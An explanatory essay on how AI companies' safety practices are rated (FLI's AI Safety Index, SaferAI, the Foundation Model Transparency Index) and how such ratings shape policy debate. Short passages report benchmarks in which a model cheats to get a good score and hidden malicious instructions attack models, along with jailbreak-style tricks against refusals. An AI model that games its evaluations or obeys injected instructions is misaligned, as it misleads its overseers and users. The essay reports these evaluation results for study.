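# How public ratings of AI companies' safety practices affect policy debate

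## How AI companies' safety practices are rated

A safety rating of an AI company is a published grade or score that an outside body gives to the company's safety practices. Documents containing these ratings are usually called scorecards or indexes. Several organisations now issue them, including a campaigning nonprofit and a team of university researchers. The raters hope to reach voters and legislators, among others, and want people who will never read a technical report on AI to be able to compare companies. They also expect bad public marks to push companies towards better behaviour. Rating methods differ a great deal, so readers need to know how a rater arrived at a C+ or a score of 34% to interpret it.

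### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

Most ratings cover frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program and analyse documents, and they can increasingly carry out long tasks without supervision. Frontier developers include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A developer's safety practices are the steps it takes to keep its models from causing serious harm, such as testing before release whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or protecting employees who report that the company has neglected safety.

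Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, explains how it will test for it, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), for example, paired levels of capability with the protections each level required, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. It released a heavily rewritten version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

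Many companies began publishing safety frameworks after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that had kept the promise and six that had not, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The frameworks that raters grade now often carry some legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although it is not yet clear exactly what will count as a violation. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must submit a framework to the EU's AI Office.

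### What the raters judge

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes the best-known rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gives letter grades for company practices twice a year. The index covers practices ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, mainly AI. It is an advocate as well as a rater, and its home page lists the index among its recent projects, next to a "Pro-Human AI Declaration".

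Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, examined a narrower set of documents in much finer detail. They scored only the safety frameworks, leaving out research papers and model cards (the documents in which developers describe a particular model and its tests). They applied 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to each of the twelve frameworks, giving 780 scores on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. A bare mention of a practice earns 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps earns 50%. Loose wording lowers the score, so a company that "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that commits to it.

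Of the twelve companies SaferAI rated, Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose to measure companies against what a mature high-risk industry would promise. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had for each criterion would still score only 51%. SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so readers can identify exactly where they disagree. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that finished third.

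SaferAI acknowledges that its scores for companies' safety frameworks rate what the companies promise rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. They also do not grade how good a promised process would be, so a company can receive credit for defining a danger threshold even if it is so high that nothing would reach it.

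The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, rates how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chat assistants and image generators. According to *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, companies earn points for what they publish about their main models in 15 areas, such as how they acquire training data and monitor models after release. The index does not rate the quality of the models. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed the criteria. IBM, which FLI does not grade, scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. A high score means that outsiders can find out what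 a company is doing, though its practices may still be alarming.

The newest of these indexes rates models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with *Toward a safer future* (2026). The firm runs each model through four public evaluations and one of its own, which tests whether common tricks can get past the model's refusals. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. For now the firm tests only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It launched the index alongside a list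 of risk types that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, whose own frameworks SaferAI scores.

Tests of models show differences that no company grade could. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a similar project by the AI safety startup Gray Swan, with 17 benchmarks. On one, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to process. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with the attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time. On another, which measures how often a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. These scores rate products rather than practices, but a newspaper reader who sees an "AI Safety Index" in July and a "Safety Index" in December might understandably miss the distinction.

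| Rater | What it judges | Coverage | Scale | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Companies' safety practices | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Letter grades from A+ (4.3) to F (0) | Summer 2026 |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Published safety frameworks | 12 companies, 65 criteria | 0–100% | Paper of December 2025; online ratings of July 2026 |
| Stanford and partner universities (as reported by Exame) | Disclosure about main models | At least 10 companies, 15 areas | 0–100 points | 2025, the third edition |
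| Artificial Analysis | Model behaviour | 56 models, 5 evaluations | Weighted mean of two percentages | December 2026 |

The raters assess such different things that they don't always rank companies in the same order. FLI's index has the broadest scope of the four, but its scorecard shows very little of how the grades are determined.

### From 37 indicators to one grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the nine companies for its Summer 2026 edition mainly by capability, using a public leaderboard of models as it stood on 11 April. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no model in the top ten then, but FLI kept it in for one more edition.

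FLI judges the companies on 37 indicators. An indicator is a single item, such as whether outsiders test a model before release, and FLI sorts the indicators into six domains, each of which gets its own grade:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests that a company runs or commissions on its current models. One indicator asks for controlled trials of whether a model makes people better at causing harm.
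- Current Harms (9) takes in results on safety benchmarks, user privacy and the record of serious incidents. Military use is new in this edition.
- Safety Frameworks (4) follows the structure that SaferAI developed.
- Existential Safety (4) concerns plans and research for keeping control of future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (4) is about company structure and whistleblowing.
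- Information Sharing (10) ranges from technical openness to lobbying on AI safety laws.

Some indicators require difficult expert assessment, while others are plain facts, such as whether a company signed the EU's Code of Practice. The indicators also include completing FLI's own survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Endorsing that statement is closer to taking a political position than to following a safety practice.

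FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources (companies' technical and policy documents, research papers, testimony and news reports). To fill the gaps, they sent each company a survey of 35 questions on matters that public documents rarely cover, including whistleblowing rules and the financial ties between a company and its external testers. Five of the nine companies replied (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai). xAI failed to reply for the first time since the index began. The staff then organized the evidence by indicator in grading sheets, with one set for each domain. For the safety frameworks, they used evidence that SaferAI had gathered, but FLI's own panel did the scoring.

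That panel had seven members, all volunteers, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. Most are academics, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, but Sneha Revanur runs the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer read the sheets for the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company a letter grade, with optional comments. The grading scales described absolute standards, so a company's grade did not depend on how the others performed.

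FLI set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers used their own judgment to grade it. One reviewer could treat the missing trials of harmful use as decisive for Risk Assessment while another gave them little weight. In Safety Frameworks, for example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- instead of an F, even though neither has published a framework, because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

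FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. It then averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. If three reviewers gave a company a B-, a C+ and a C, its domain score would be (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3, or 2.33, which is a C+. Finally, FLI averages the six domain scores and converts the result back to a letter.

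The final average weights indicators unequally, because each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score no matter how many indicators it has. If a reviewer gives all the indicators in a domain equal weight, each of the four in Governance & Accountability makes up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing about 1.7%. A company's whistleblowing record then counts two and a half times as much as its openness about the instructions it gives its models.

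### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
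| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company scored above a C+ overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index, or above a D+ in its Existential Safety category. The top three companies scored well above the rest. Google DeepMind, in third place, led Meta by 0.69, which is more than the gap between Google DeepMind and first-place Anthropic. Mistral, which ranked last in its first appearance, objected that the index's framework does not suit the way it develops models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

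### Where one letter ends and the next begins

Several of these scores are just below the next letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, 0.04 short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. xAI's 0.65 is an F, 0.05 short of a D-. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, 0.02 short of a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, and FLI marked the fall with a downward arrow on the scorecard.

OpenAI had scored 2.31 in that edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), so its score fell by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much over the same period, from 2.08 to 2.01, and its grade stayed at C, with no arrow.

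A few slightly lower grades would be enough to reduce OpenAI's overall score by 0.03. If all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in all six domains, the score would be an average of 42 letter grades, and changing one grade from a C+ to a C would lower it by about 0.007. Four such changes would account for the entire fall. In fact, not every reviewer graded every domain, so each grade counted for more and even fewer changes would have been enough. The panel also went from eight reviewers to seven, with two leaving and one joining, and FLI added two indicators. Either change could have lowered the score by 0.03 without any change at OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check what caused the fall, because FLI keeps the individual grades and the spread between reviewers confidential.

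FLI was inconsistent about this boundary. Its scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but the opening paragraph of its results section gives the same score of 2.28 as a C+. FLI also doesn't explain how it converts scores to letters. All 17 overall grades in the two editions are consistent with giving each company the highest letter whose value its score reaches. A rater could just as reasonably choose the nearest letter, which would change six of the nine grades without any change in the reviewers' judgements. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek a D- each, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would rise to a D.

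Letter grades can also obscure differences between companies. The top three companies all have a C+ in Risk Assessment, yet the Future of Life Institute (FLI) names OpenAI as the leader in that domain. OpenAI's lead appears only in the numerical scores. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports its domain score as 2.54, which is well within the C+ band. FLI's web page for the index describes a coarser scale with no pluses or minuses. If FLI graded on that scale and kept its apparent rule, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would share a C, Meta would have the only D, and the other five would fail.

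The underlying scores still have some value. Companies scoring 2.66 and 0.33 are far apart under any grading rule, and no plausible change to the panel would reverse their order. But a reader who sees only that OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C learns almost nothing about the company.

### Whom the index is for, and what it takes on trust

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the format of its index as "accessible to specialists and general audiences alike". According to its two-page summary, FLI wants to counter competitive pressures that may reward companies for putting profit before safety. It aims to do this by making companies' practices visible and comparable, so that poor performance damages a company's reputation. It also wants to help policymakers and the public tell genuine safety measures from "empty commitments".

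The limited evidence available to reviewers makes that last aim hard to achieve. Companies decide what they disclose, and FLI concedes that it is difficult to tell a company that does little from one that reports little. FLI cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore warns readers not to treat the scores as certificates of how safely any particular model performs. Reviewers have very little information about some practices. For example, developers rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could run without the developer's safeguards, so reviewers can grade a company's security promises but not its security spending.

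## What theory predicts about ratings, debate and unmeasured work

A rating can affect AI policy by changing what voters and legislators believe or what companies do. Researchers had theories about both long before anyone rated an AI company. Political scientists have worked out when someone who knows little about a subject can rely on another person's word, and sociologists have studied what happens to an argument once somebody puts a number on it. Economists have modeled how people behave when they are rewarded only for the part of a job that is easy to measure. None of these theories is about AI, but each implies something we should be able to observe if it holds for safety ratings.

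### When a non-expert can rely on a grade

Voters who never read a safety framework can still use a cue, which is a short signal from a source, such as a grade or an endorsement, that replaces detailed knowledge. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins modelled when this works in their 1998 book on whether citizens can learn what they need to know. Lupia (2004), in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma*, counts a voter as competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. By that standard, a voter who knows almost nothing about AI can still choose well if she follows the right source.

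In the model, a listener has to choose between two options, such as voting for or against a proposal. A speaker tells her that the proposal is better or worse than the alternative, and he may be lying. She isn't sure whether he is informed or shares her interests. If she is inclined to believe him, an informed speaker who shares her interests will tell the truth, and one with opposing interests will lie. An uninformed speaker says whatever he expects will get him the result he prefers. So the listener can learn from him only if she thinks he is more likely than not to share her interests and there is some chance he knows the answer.

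A small example, not from the book, shows how the two doubts combine. Suppose the listener starts out thinking the proposal is equally likely to be better or worse, and an uninformed speaker is equally likely to call it either. Let k be the probability she assigns to the speaker being informed, and c the probability she assigns to his sharing her interests. If he says "better", she should believe it with probability 0.5 + k(c − 0.5). If k and c are both 0.9, that is 86%. If k is still 0.9 but c is only 0.6, it falls to 59%, so his expertise has little effect on her when she doubts his motives.

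That is a problem for a rater that is also an advocate. FLI's mostly academic panel will convince many people that it knows the subject, but its index also rewards companies for endorsing a call to ban superintelligence. A voter who is worried about superintelligence will probably see FLI as being on her side, while a voter who wants faster progress may conclude the opposite. The theory predicts that the same C+ will move the worried voter more, and that the grade's effect will change if the rater's name does. If people respond to a C+ the same way no matter who awards it, they are probably reading it like a school grade, without considering the source.

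Institutions can make up for doubts about a speaker's motives. Jurors believe witnesses they have never met, partly because lawyers cross-examine them and because lying under oath is a crime. Lupia and McCubbins add three such forces to their model: a chance that the truth comes out, a penalty for lying, and the effort required to speak. Critics can verify some ratings. They can catch a bad score in SaferAI's published reasoning, but not in FLI's confidential grades. The effort required to speak is a weaker reassurance. Grading nine companies on 37 indicators takes a lot of work, which suggests that the rater cares about the result, but a rater whose interests oppose the voter's might care just as much.

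Raters can also disclose their ties. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Kevin Klyman took a job in October 2025 at Google, which earlier editions of the index had scored. They add that all the scores were final before then, that he was not involved in the project afterwards, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Readers need this sort of information to judge whose interests a rater shares, but few people who see a score in a newspaper will come across it.

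A cue that persuades people can still mislead them. Lupia stresses that a listener without much prior information chooses competently only if her beliefs about the speaker are correct. Someone who wrongly trusts a rater will confidently make the wrong choice. Under cue theory, a person who can't judge AI companies therefore has to judge their raters instead. This is usually easier (it takes a minute on FLI's website to learn that it campaigns on AI), but it still takes work, which grows with the number of raters.

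AI safety grades also fit Lupia and McCubbins's model imperfectly. In the model, the speaker gives advice about the choice the listener faces, but a C+ for Anthropic isn't direct advice on whether to support a bill that requires outside testing. One voter could take the low grades as a reason to regulate, and another could take Anthropic's lead as a sign that companies already compete on safety. I therefore expect grades to affect choices between companies more than choices between policies, unless the rater also endorses a bill.

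Although politics is their full-time job, legislators face hundreds or thousands of bills, and Lupia notes that most also rely on shortcuts for most bills. For either audience, a cue works only if people notice it, remember it and think of it when they choose, so a single letter grade has an obvious advantage over 37 indicators.

### Turning unlike practices into one number

FLI had to put whistleblower protection, tests for dangerous capabilities and user privacy on the same scale to give Anthropic a 2.66. Sociologists call this commensuration, or comparing different things by a common measure, as we compare bread and haircuts by price. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens set out a framework for studying commensuration and treat it as a form of power. In 2008 they complained that sociologists had been reluctant to study quantification in its own right, but Berman and Hirschman (2018) write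 in *The Sociology of Quantification* that this has clearly changed.

A common scale has advantages for public debate. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a company that promotes its testing is doing better than a rival that promotes its openness. Shared indicators let people ask why one company scores lower than another on the same item. They also let critics challenge a rater's specific choices, such as how much weight it gives to whistleblowing.

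However, a single number hides trade-offs from most readers. Because FLI's domains count equally, a company that drops a full grade in Existential Safety can make up the loss by gaining a full grade in Information Sharing. Some people would reject that trade under any weighting, because they think no amount of openness makes up for having no plan to control a very powerful AI. In Espeland and Stevens's terms, they consider the two incommensurable.

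A rater who took that view could cap each company's overall grade at its worst domain grade. On FLI's Summer 2026 grades, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie on a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail. The reviewers' judgements would be the same, but Anthropic would no longer be alone in first place.

Raters and their critics have already argued over a trade-off of this kind. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) awarded one point for each of 100 indicators. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) replied in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published by the open-source AI research group EleutherAI. They objected that releasing a model's weights and training data, which they consider the most basic forms of transparency, earned only three of those points. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48%,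 and they argued that an index built for researchers would have given it zero. They disclosed that they had a stake in the matter through ties to an open model that the index had scored. Because the index published more than its totals, readers can still settle much of this dispute by deciding whom the information is for.

If commensuration narrows debate, newspapers and politicians should quote overall grades far more often than domain grades, and emphasize small changes that cross a cut-off, like OpenAI's fall of 0.03. Practices that have no indicator should gradually drop out of the discussion. If shared criteria improve debate, people should cite particular indicators and argue about how much each should count. Both could happen at once if, for example, newspapers put the letter grade in headlines while legislative staff read the indicators.

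### How raters expect to change companies

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they expected their index to make companies more transparent. The scores would show where each company lagged behind the others, so journalists and campaigners could press it on those points, and later editions would show which companies had improved. They also expected the index to help employees who work on ethics and safety. They thought some companies said nothing about certain topics only because nobody there had considered disclosing them, and that a list of indicators with reasons attached would help employees make the case to their bosses.

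Legislators could use the indicators too. Bommasani and colleagues cite a draft of the EU's AI Act that required companies to summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. They thought legislators might find that wording too vague and borrow the index's more specific definition. An index could influence a law this way even if voters had never heard of the index.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) repeated most of this account in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and added investors and customers to the groups that might apply pressure. They also warned that it is very hard to establish why a company changes its disclosures, because companies rarely give their reasons and several causes usually act together. Their theory predicts that scores will rise after a rating, but a new law or a demanding customer could also raise them.

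The dispute over gaming is about how easily companies can raise their scores. In 2023, 82 indicators were each satisfied by at least one company, yet the best overall score was 54. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that companies could improve quickly by copying their competitors. In its reply, EleutherAI saw copying as a way for companies to look transparent. It called the index mostly "pay-to-win", because a large company can hire people to write a document for every indicator, useful or not, while a small research group cannot. It also cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

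Bommasani and colleagues concede part of this. Under their rules, a company could earn some points by stating that it does not share a piece of information and explaining why. A company that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would get the point for wages, while one that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. They reply that disclosure is a necessary first step. The wage example partly supports them, since a journalist could make good use of a published wage of one cent. Padding is harder to defend. If gaming is common, scores should rise while outsiders learn little they can use, and companies with large policy staffs should gain the most.

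### When scored work displaces unscored work

A rating could do harm even if every company responded honestly. Suppose a company moves its best engineers from securing its models, which raters can barely observe, to running tests that earn a better grade. The tests are useful, but the company may be less safe overall. Economists call it crowding out when rewards for scored work reduce unscored work, and a spillover when they increase it.

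The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies employers and workers. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In their model, a reward affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention, so an employer should reward a measurable task less when it competes with important tasks that are hard to measure.

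How a bonus for one task affects another depends on whether doing more of the first makes the second harder or easier. If an hour of test preparation leaves less time for essays, the two tasks are substitutes, and a bonus for test scores reduces essay teaching. If good test preparation makes essays easier to teach, the tasks are complements, and the bonus increases both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that paying no bonus can be best. They consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and that an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other. Any bonus for speed then leads the builder to spend all his effort on speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee. This only works because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus.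 The result also depends on the tasks competing in this extreme way for the builder's effort, and safety work at an AI company is unlikely to be that interchangeable.

### A simplified model of a rated company

A smaller model, constructed here for illustration, shows what happens between the extremes. A company chooses an amount of scored safety work, m, and an amount of unscored safety work, u, to maximise:

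(b + r)m + bu − (m² + u²)/2 − γmu

Here b is the company's own motive for safety work, such as the beliefs of its staff or fear of lawsuits, and r is the extra reward the rating brings for scored work. The squared terms make each kind of work more costly as the company does more of it. The last term, with γ between −1 and 1, represents how much the two kinds of work compete. Doing more of one raises the cost of the other when γ is positive and lowers it when γ is negative.

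The company keeps adding each kind of work until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. For scored work, that means m + γu = b + r, and for unscored work, u + γm = b. Solving the two equations together gives:

m = (b + r − γb)/(1 − γ²)

u = (b − γ(b + r))/(1 − γ²)

Now set b to 1 and introduce a rating that raises r from 0 to 0.5.

| How the work interacts | Scored work, m | Unscored work, u |
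|---|---|---|
| Competes (γ = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| Independent (γ = 0) | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Mutually helpful (γ = −0.5) | 2.00 → 2.67 | 2.00 → 2.33 |

The same reward halves unscored work in the first row and increases it by a sixth in the last. In every row, each extra unit of scored work changes unscored work by −γ units, so when γ is 0.5, the company does half a unit less unscored work for each unit it adds.

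A company can become safer even when scored work crowds out unscored work, because the scored work has value too. Suppose a unit of unscored work matters w times as much as a unit of scored work, so that total safety is m + wu. Each extra unit of scored work displaces γ units of unscored work, so it changes the total by 1 − wγ. When γ is positive, total safety falls only if w is greater than 1/γ. With γ at 0.5, unscored work has to matter more than twice as much as scored work for the total to fall. If it matters three times as much, the total falls from 2.67 to 2.33, but if the two matter equally, it rises from 1.33 to 1.67. When γ is zero or negative, extra scored work always raises total safety.

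A critic who says that ratings make companies less safe therefore needs to show both that scored and unscored work compete and that the raters left out work that matters much more than what they included. The second claim is plausible for some practices, such as protecting model weights from theft, which might matter more than several of FLI's disclosure indicators combined. It is much less plausible for safety work in general, because the raters chose the practices they thought most important.

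The reward r also depends on the audience. An employer can set the size of a bonus, but a rater depends on voters, customers or legislators to respond to its grades. If the cue fails and they ignore a C+, r is close to zero, and the rating neither improves scored work nor crowds out other work.

The model leaves out false reporting. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a state test. An AI company could likewise overstate its testing to a rater that cannot check the claim. If exaggerating takes less effort than doing the work, a larger reward may raise the score with little change in m or u.

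It also lets the company expand its total safety effort. With a fixed safety budget, each unit of scored work displaces one unit of unscored work, so total safety falls if unscored work matters even slightly more than scored work. Crowding out is therefore a more serious worry at a company whose safety team cannot hire.

In the model, every unit of scored work earns the same reward, r. With letter grades, however, a company just below a cut-off has much more to gain from a small improvement than a company in the middle of a grade band. Raters also change their criteria, so a company that expects a practice to be scored next year has a reason to start on it now, which would weaken crowding out.

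Crowding out, spillover and gaming can all produce the same rising score. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure the work that the rating leaves out, as they have done in some other rated industries. This is unusually hard for AI companies, since much of their unscored work is left out because outsiders cannot see it.

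## Whether different ratings agree

Public ratings can settle an argument about which AI company is safer only if the raters measure the same thing. If two raters rank the companies in the same order, it matters less which rating a voter saw in the news. If the rankings differ, the voter needs to know whether the raters looked at different practices, judged the same practices differently, or had different priorities.

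### The five companies that all three rate

The ranks below cover only the five companies that FLI, SaferAI and the Stanford-led team all rate. They come from FLI's Summer 2026 index, SaferAI's scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), and the Stanford-led team's 2025 transparency scores (Wan and colleagues).

| Company | FLI | SaferAI | Stanford |
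|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation expresses how well two rankings match as a number between −1 and 1. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

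Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. FLI and SaferAI differ by one place each on Google DeepMind and Meta, so Σd² is 1 + 1 = 2. With five companies, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. FLI and Stanford also differ by one place on two companies, so ρ is again 0.9. SaferAI and Stanford differ by two places on Google DeepMind and one place each on OpenAI and Meta, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 0.7.

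Five companies are too few for these high correlations to establish much. There are 120 ways to rank five companies, and 14 of them would match a given ranking at 0.7 or better, so two raters who ranked the companies at random would agree that well about 12% of the time. Most of the agreement also comes from Anthropic and xAI, which are at the two ends of the table. If we drop them and rank only the middle three, FLI's correlation with each of the other raters falls to 0.5, and the correlation between SaferAI and Stanford is −0.5. SaferAI's order for the middle three depends on a single percentage point, since it gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%.

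FLI and Stanford also both rate Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, and SaferAI and Stanford also both rate Amazon. Including these companies lowers the agreement between the ratings.

| Pair of raters | Companies | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI and SaferAI | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| FLI and Stanford | 5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| FLI and Stanford | 8 | 18 | 0.79 |
| SaferAI and Stanford | 5 | 6 | 0.70 |
| SaferAI and Stanford | 6 | 16 | 0.54 |

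The ratings also cover different periods. Stanford judged each company's flagship models as of May 2025, and SaferAI judged Anthropic's policy from the same month, since replaced. FLI collected evidence until June 2026. In FLI's previous edition, which is closer in time to the other two ratings, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. Using that edition lowers FLI's correlation with SaferAI from 0.9 to 0.7 and its correlation with Stanford to 0.8. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so its current order may be different too.

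### Agreement that is partly built in

FLI's and SaferAI's ratings are not fully independent, because FLI's panel grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence. If SaferAI missed an important passage in a company's framework, both ratings could be wrong in the same way.

The borrowed domain doesn't explain the 0.9, because removing it from FLI's scores leaves all five companies in the same order. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 means that its six domain scores add up to 13.68. If its C+ for frameworks stands for a score between 2.3 and 2.7, as FLI's other grades suggest, its other five domains average between 2.20 and 2.28. The same calculation gives Google DeepMind an average of at most 2.01.

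All three raters also work mainly from what companies choose to publish, a subtler dependence that is harder to remove. They may agree because they all reward companies that communicate well. The five companies that answered FLI's survey took the top five places in its ranking. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators and also gives reviewers more material to credit. Stanford sends each company its draft scores before publication, and Wan and colleagues report that the average score rose by 9.7 points as companies clarified or added disclosures. Careful companies may simply be more willing to answer questions, but a company with good practices and an overworked policy team would probably score too low with every rater.

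Anthropic is a partial counterexample. It did not prepare a report for Stanford in 2025, so the researchers collected its information themselves, but it still came first among the five.

### Why raters of corporate conduct disagree

Investors have much more experience with this problem. Several firms sell ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance conduct, usually called ESG ratings, and fund managers use them to choose shares. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six large ESG raters on more than 900 companies that all six covered. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings, by comparison, correlate at above 0.9 across the big agencies. (These are correlations between scores, so they are not strictly comparable with the rank correlations above.)

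Berg and his co-authors attributed the disagreement to differences in scope, measurement and weights. Scope is the set of topics a rater covers. One rater may count a company's lobbying, for example, and another may ignore it. Measurement is how a rater judges a topic. Two raters may both score the treatment of workers, one by staff turnover and the other by the number of labour lawsuits. Weights are how much each topic contributes to the final score.

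To separate the three, they sorted about 700 indicators from the six raters into 64 common categories. For each rater, they gave every company a score in each category the rater covered, then estimated the weights that best reproduced the rater's published ratings from those scores. They used the scores and weights to calculate how much of the gap between two raters came from each of the three.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. The ratings also showed a "rater effect", in which a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with the same rater in others. This suggests that raters' overall view of a company influences their judgement of particular topics.

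Giving the six ESG raters the same weights would have removed very little of their disagreement. Most arguments about ratings are nevertheless about weights, perhaps because weights are easy to see and object to.

### Differences in scope

Five companies are too few to repeat that calculation for AI, but the published scores allow rough versions. Differences in scope explain much of the disagreement. Stanford ranks Google above OpenAI, the reverse of FLI's order, largely because a third of Stanford's indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. OpenAI earned at most three of the 34 points available for those indicators.

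The order changes if we count only the 17 Stanford indicators on risks, safeguards and monitoring after release, which are closest to what the other raters judge. The percentages that Wan and colleagues publish for each area give OpenAI 12 of the 17 points, Anthropic 11, Google 6, Meta 3 and xAI none. OpenAI is then well ahead of Google, as it is in FLI's index, and narrowly ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI would probably stay ahead of Google under a slightly different choice of indicators, because the gap between them is large.

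Stelling and colleagues also cite scope to explain why they rank Meta above Google DeepMind. They read only the safety frameworks and found that Meta commits more explicitly to working out how a disaster could happen and to monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind uses more optional wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that also covers research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

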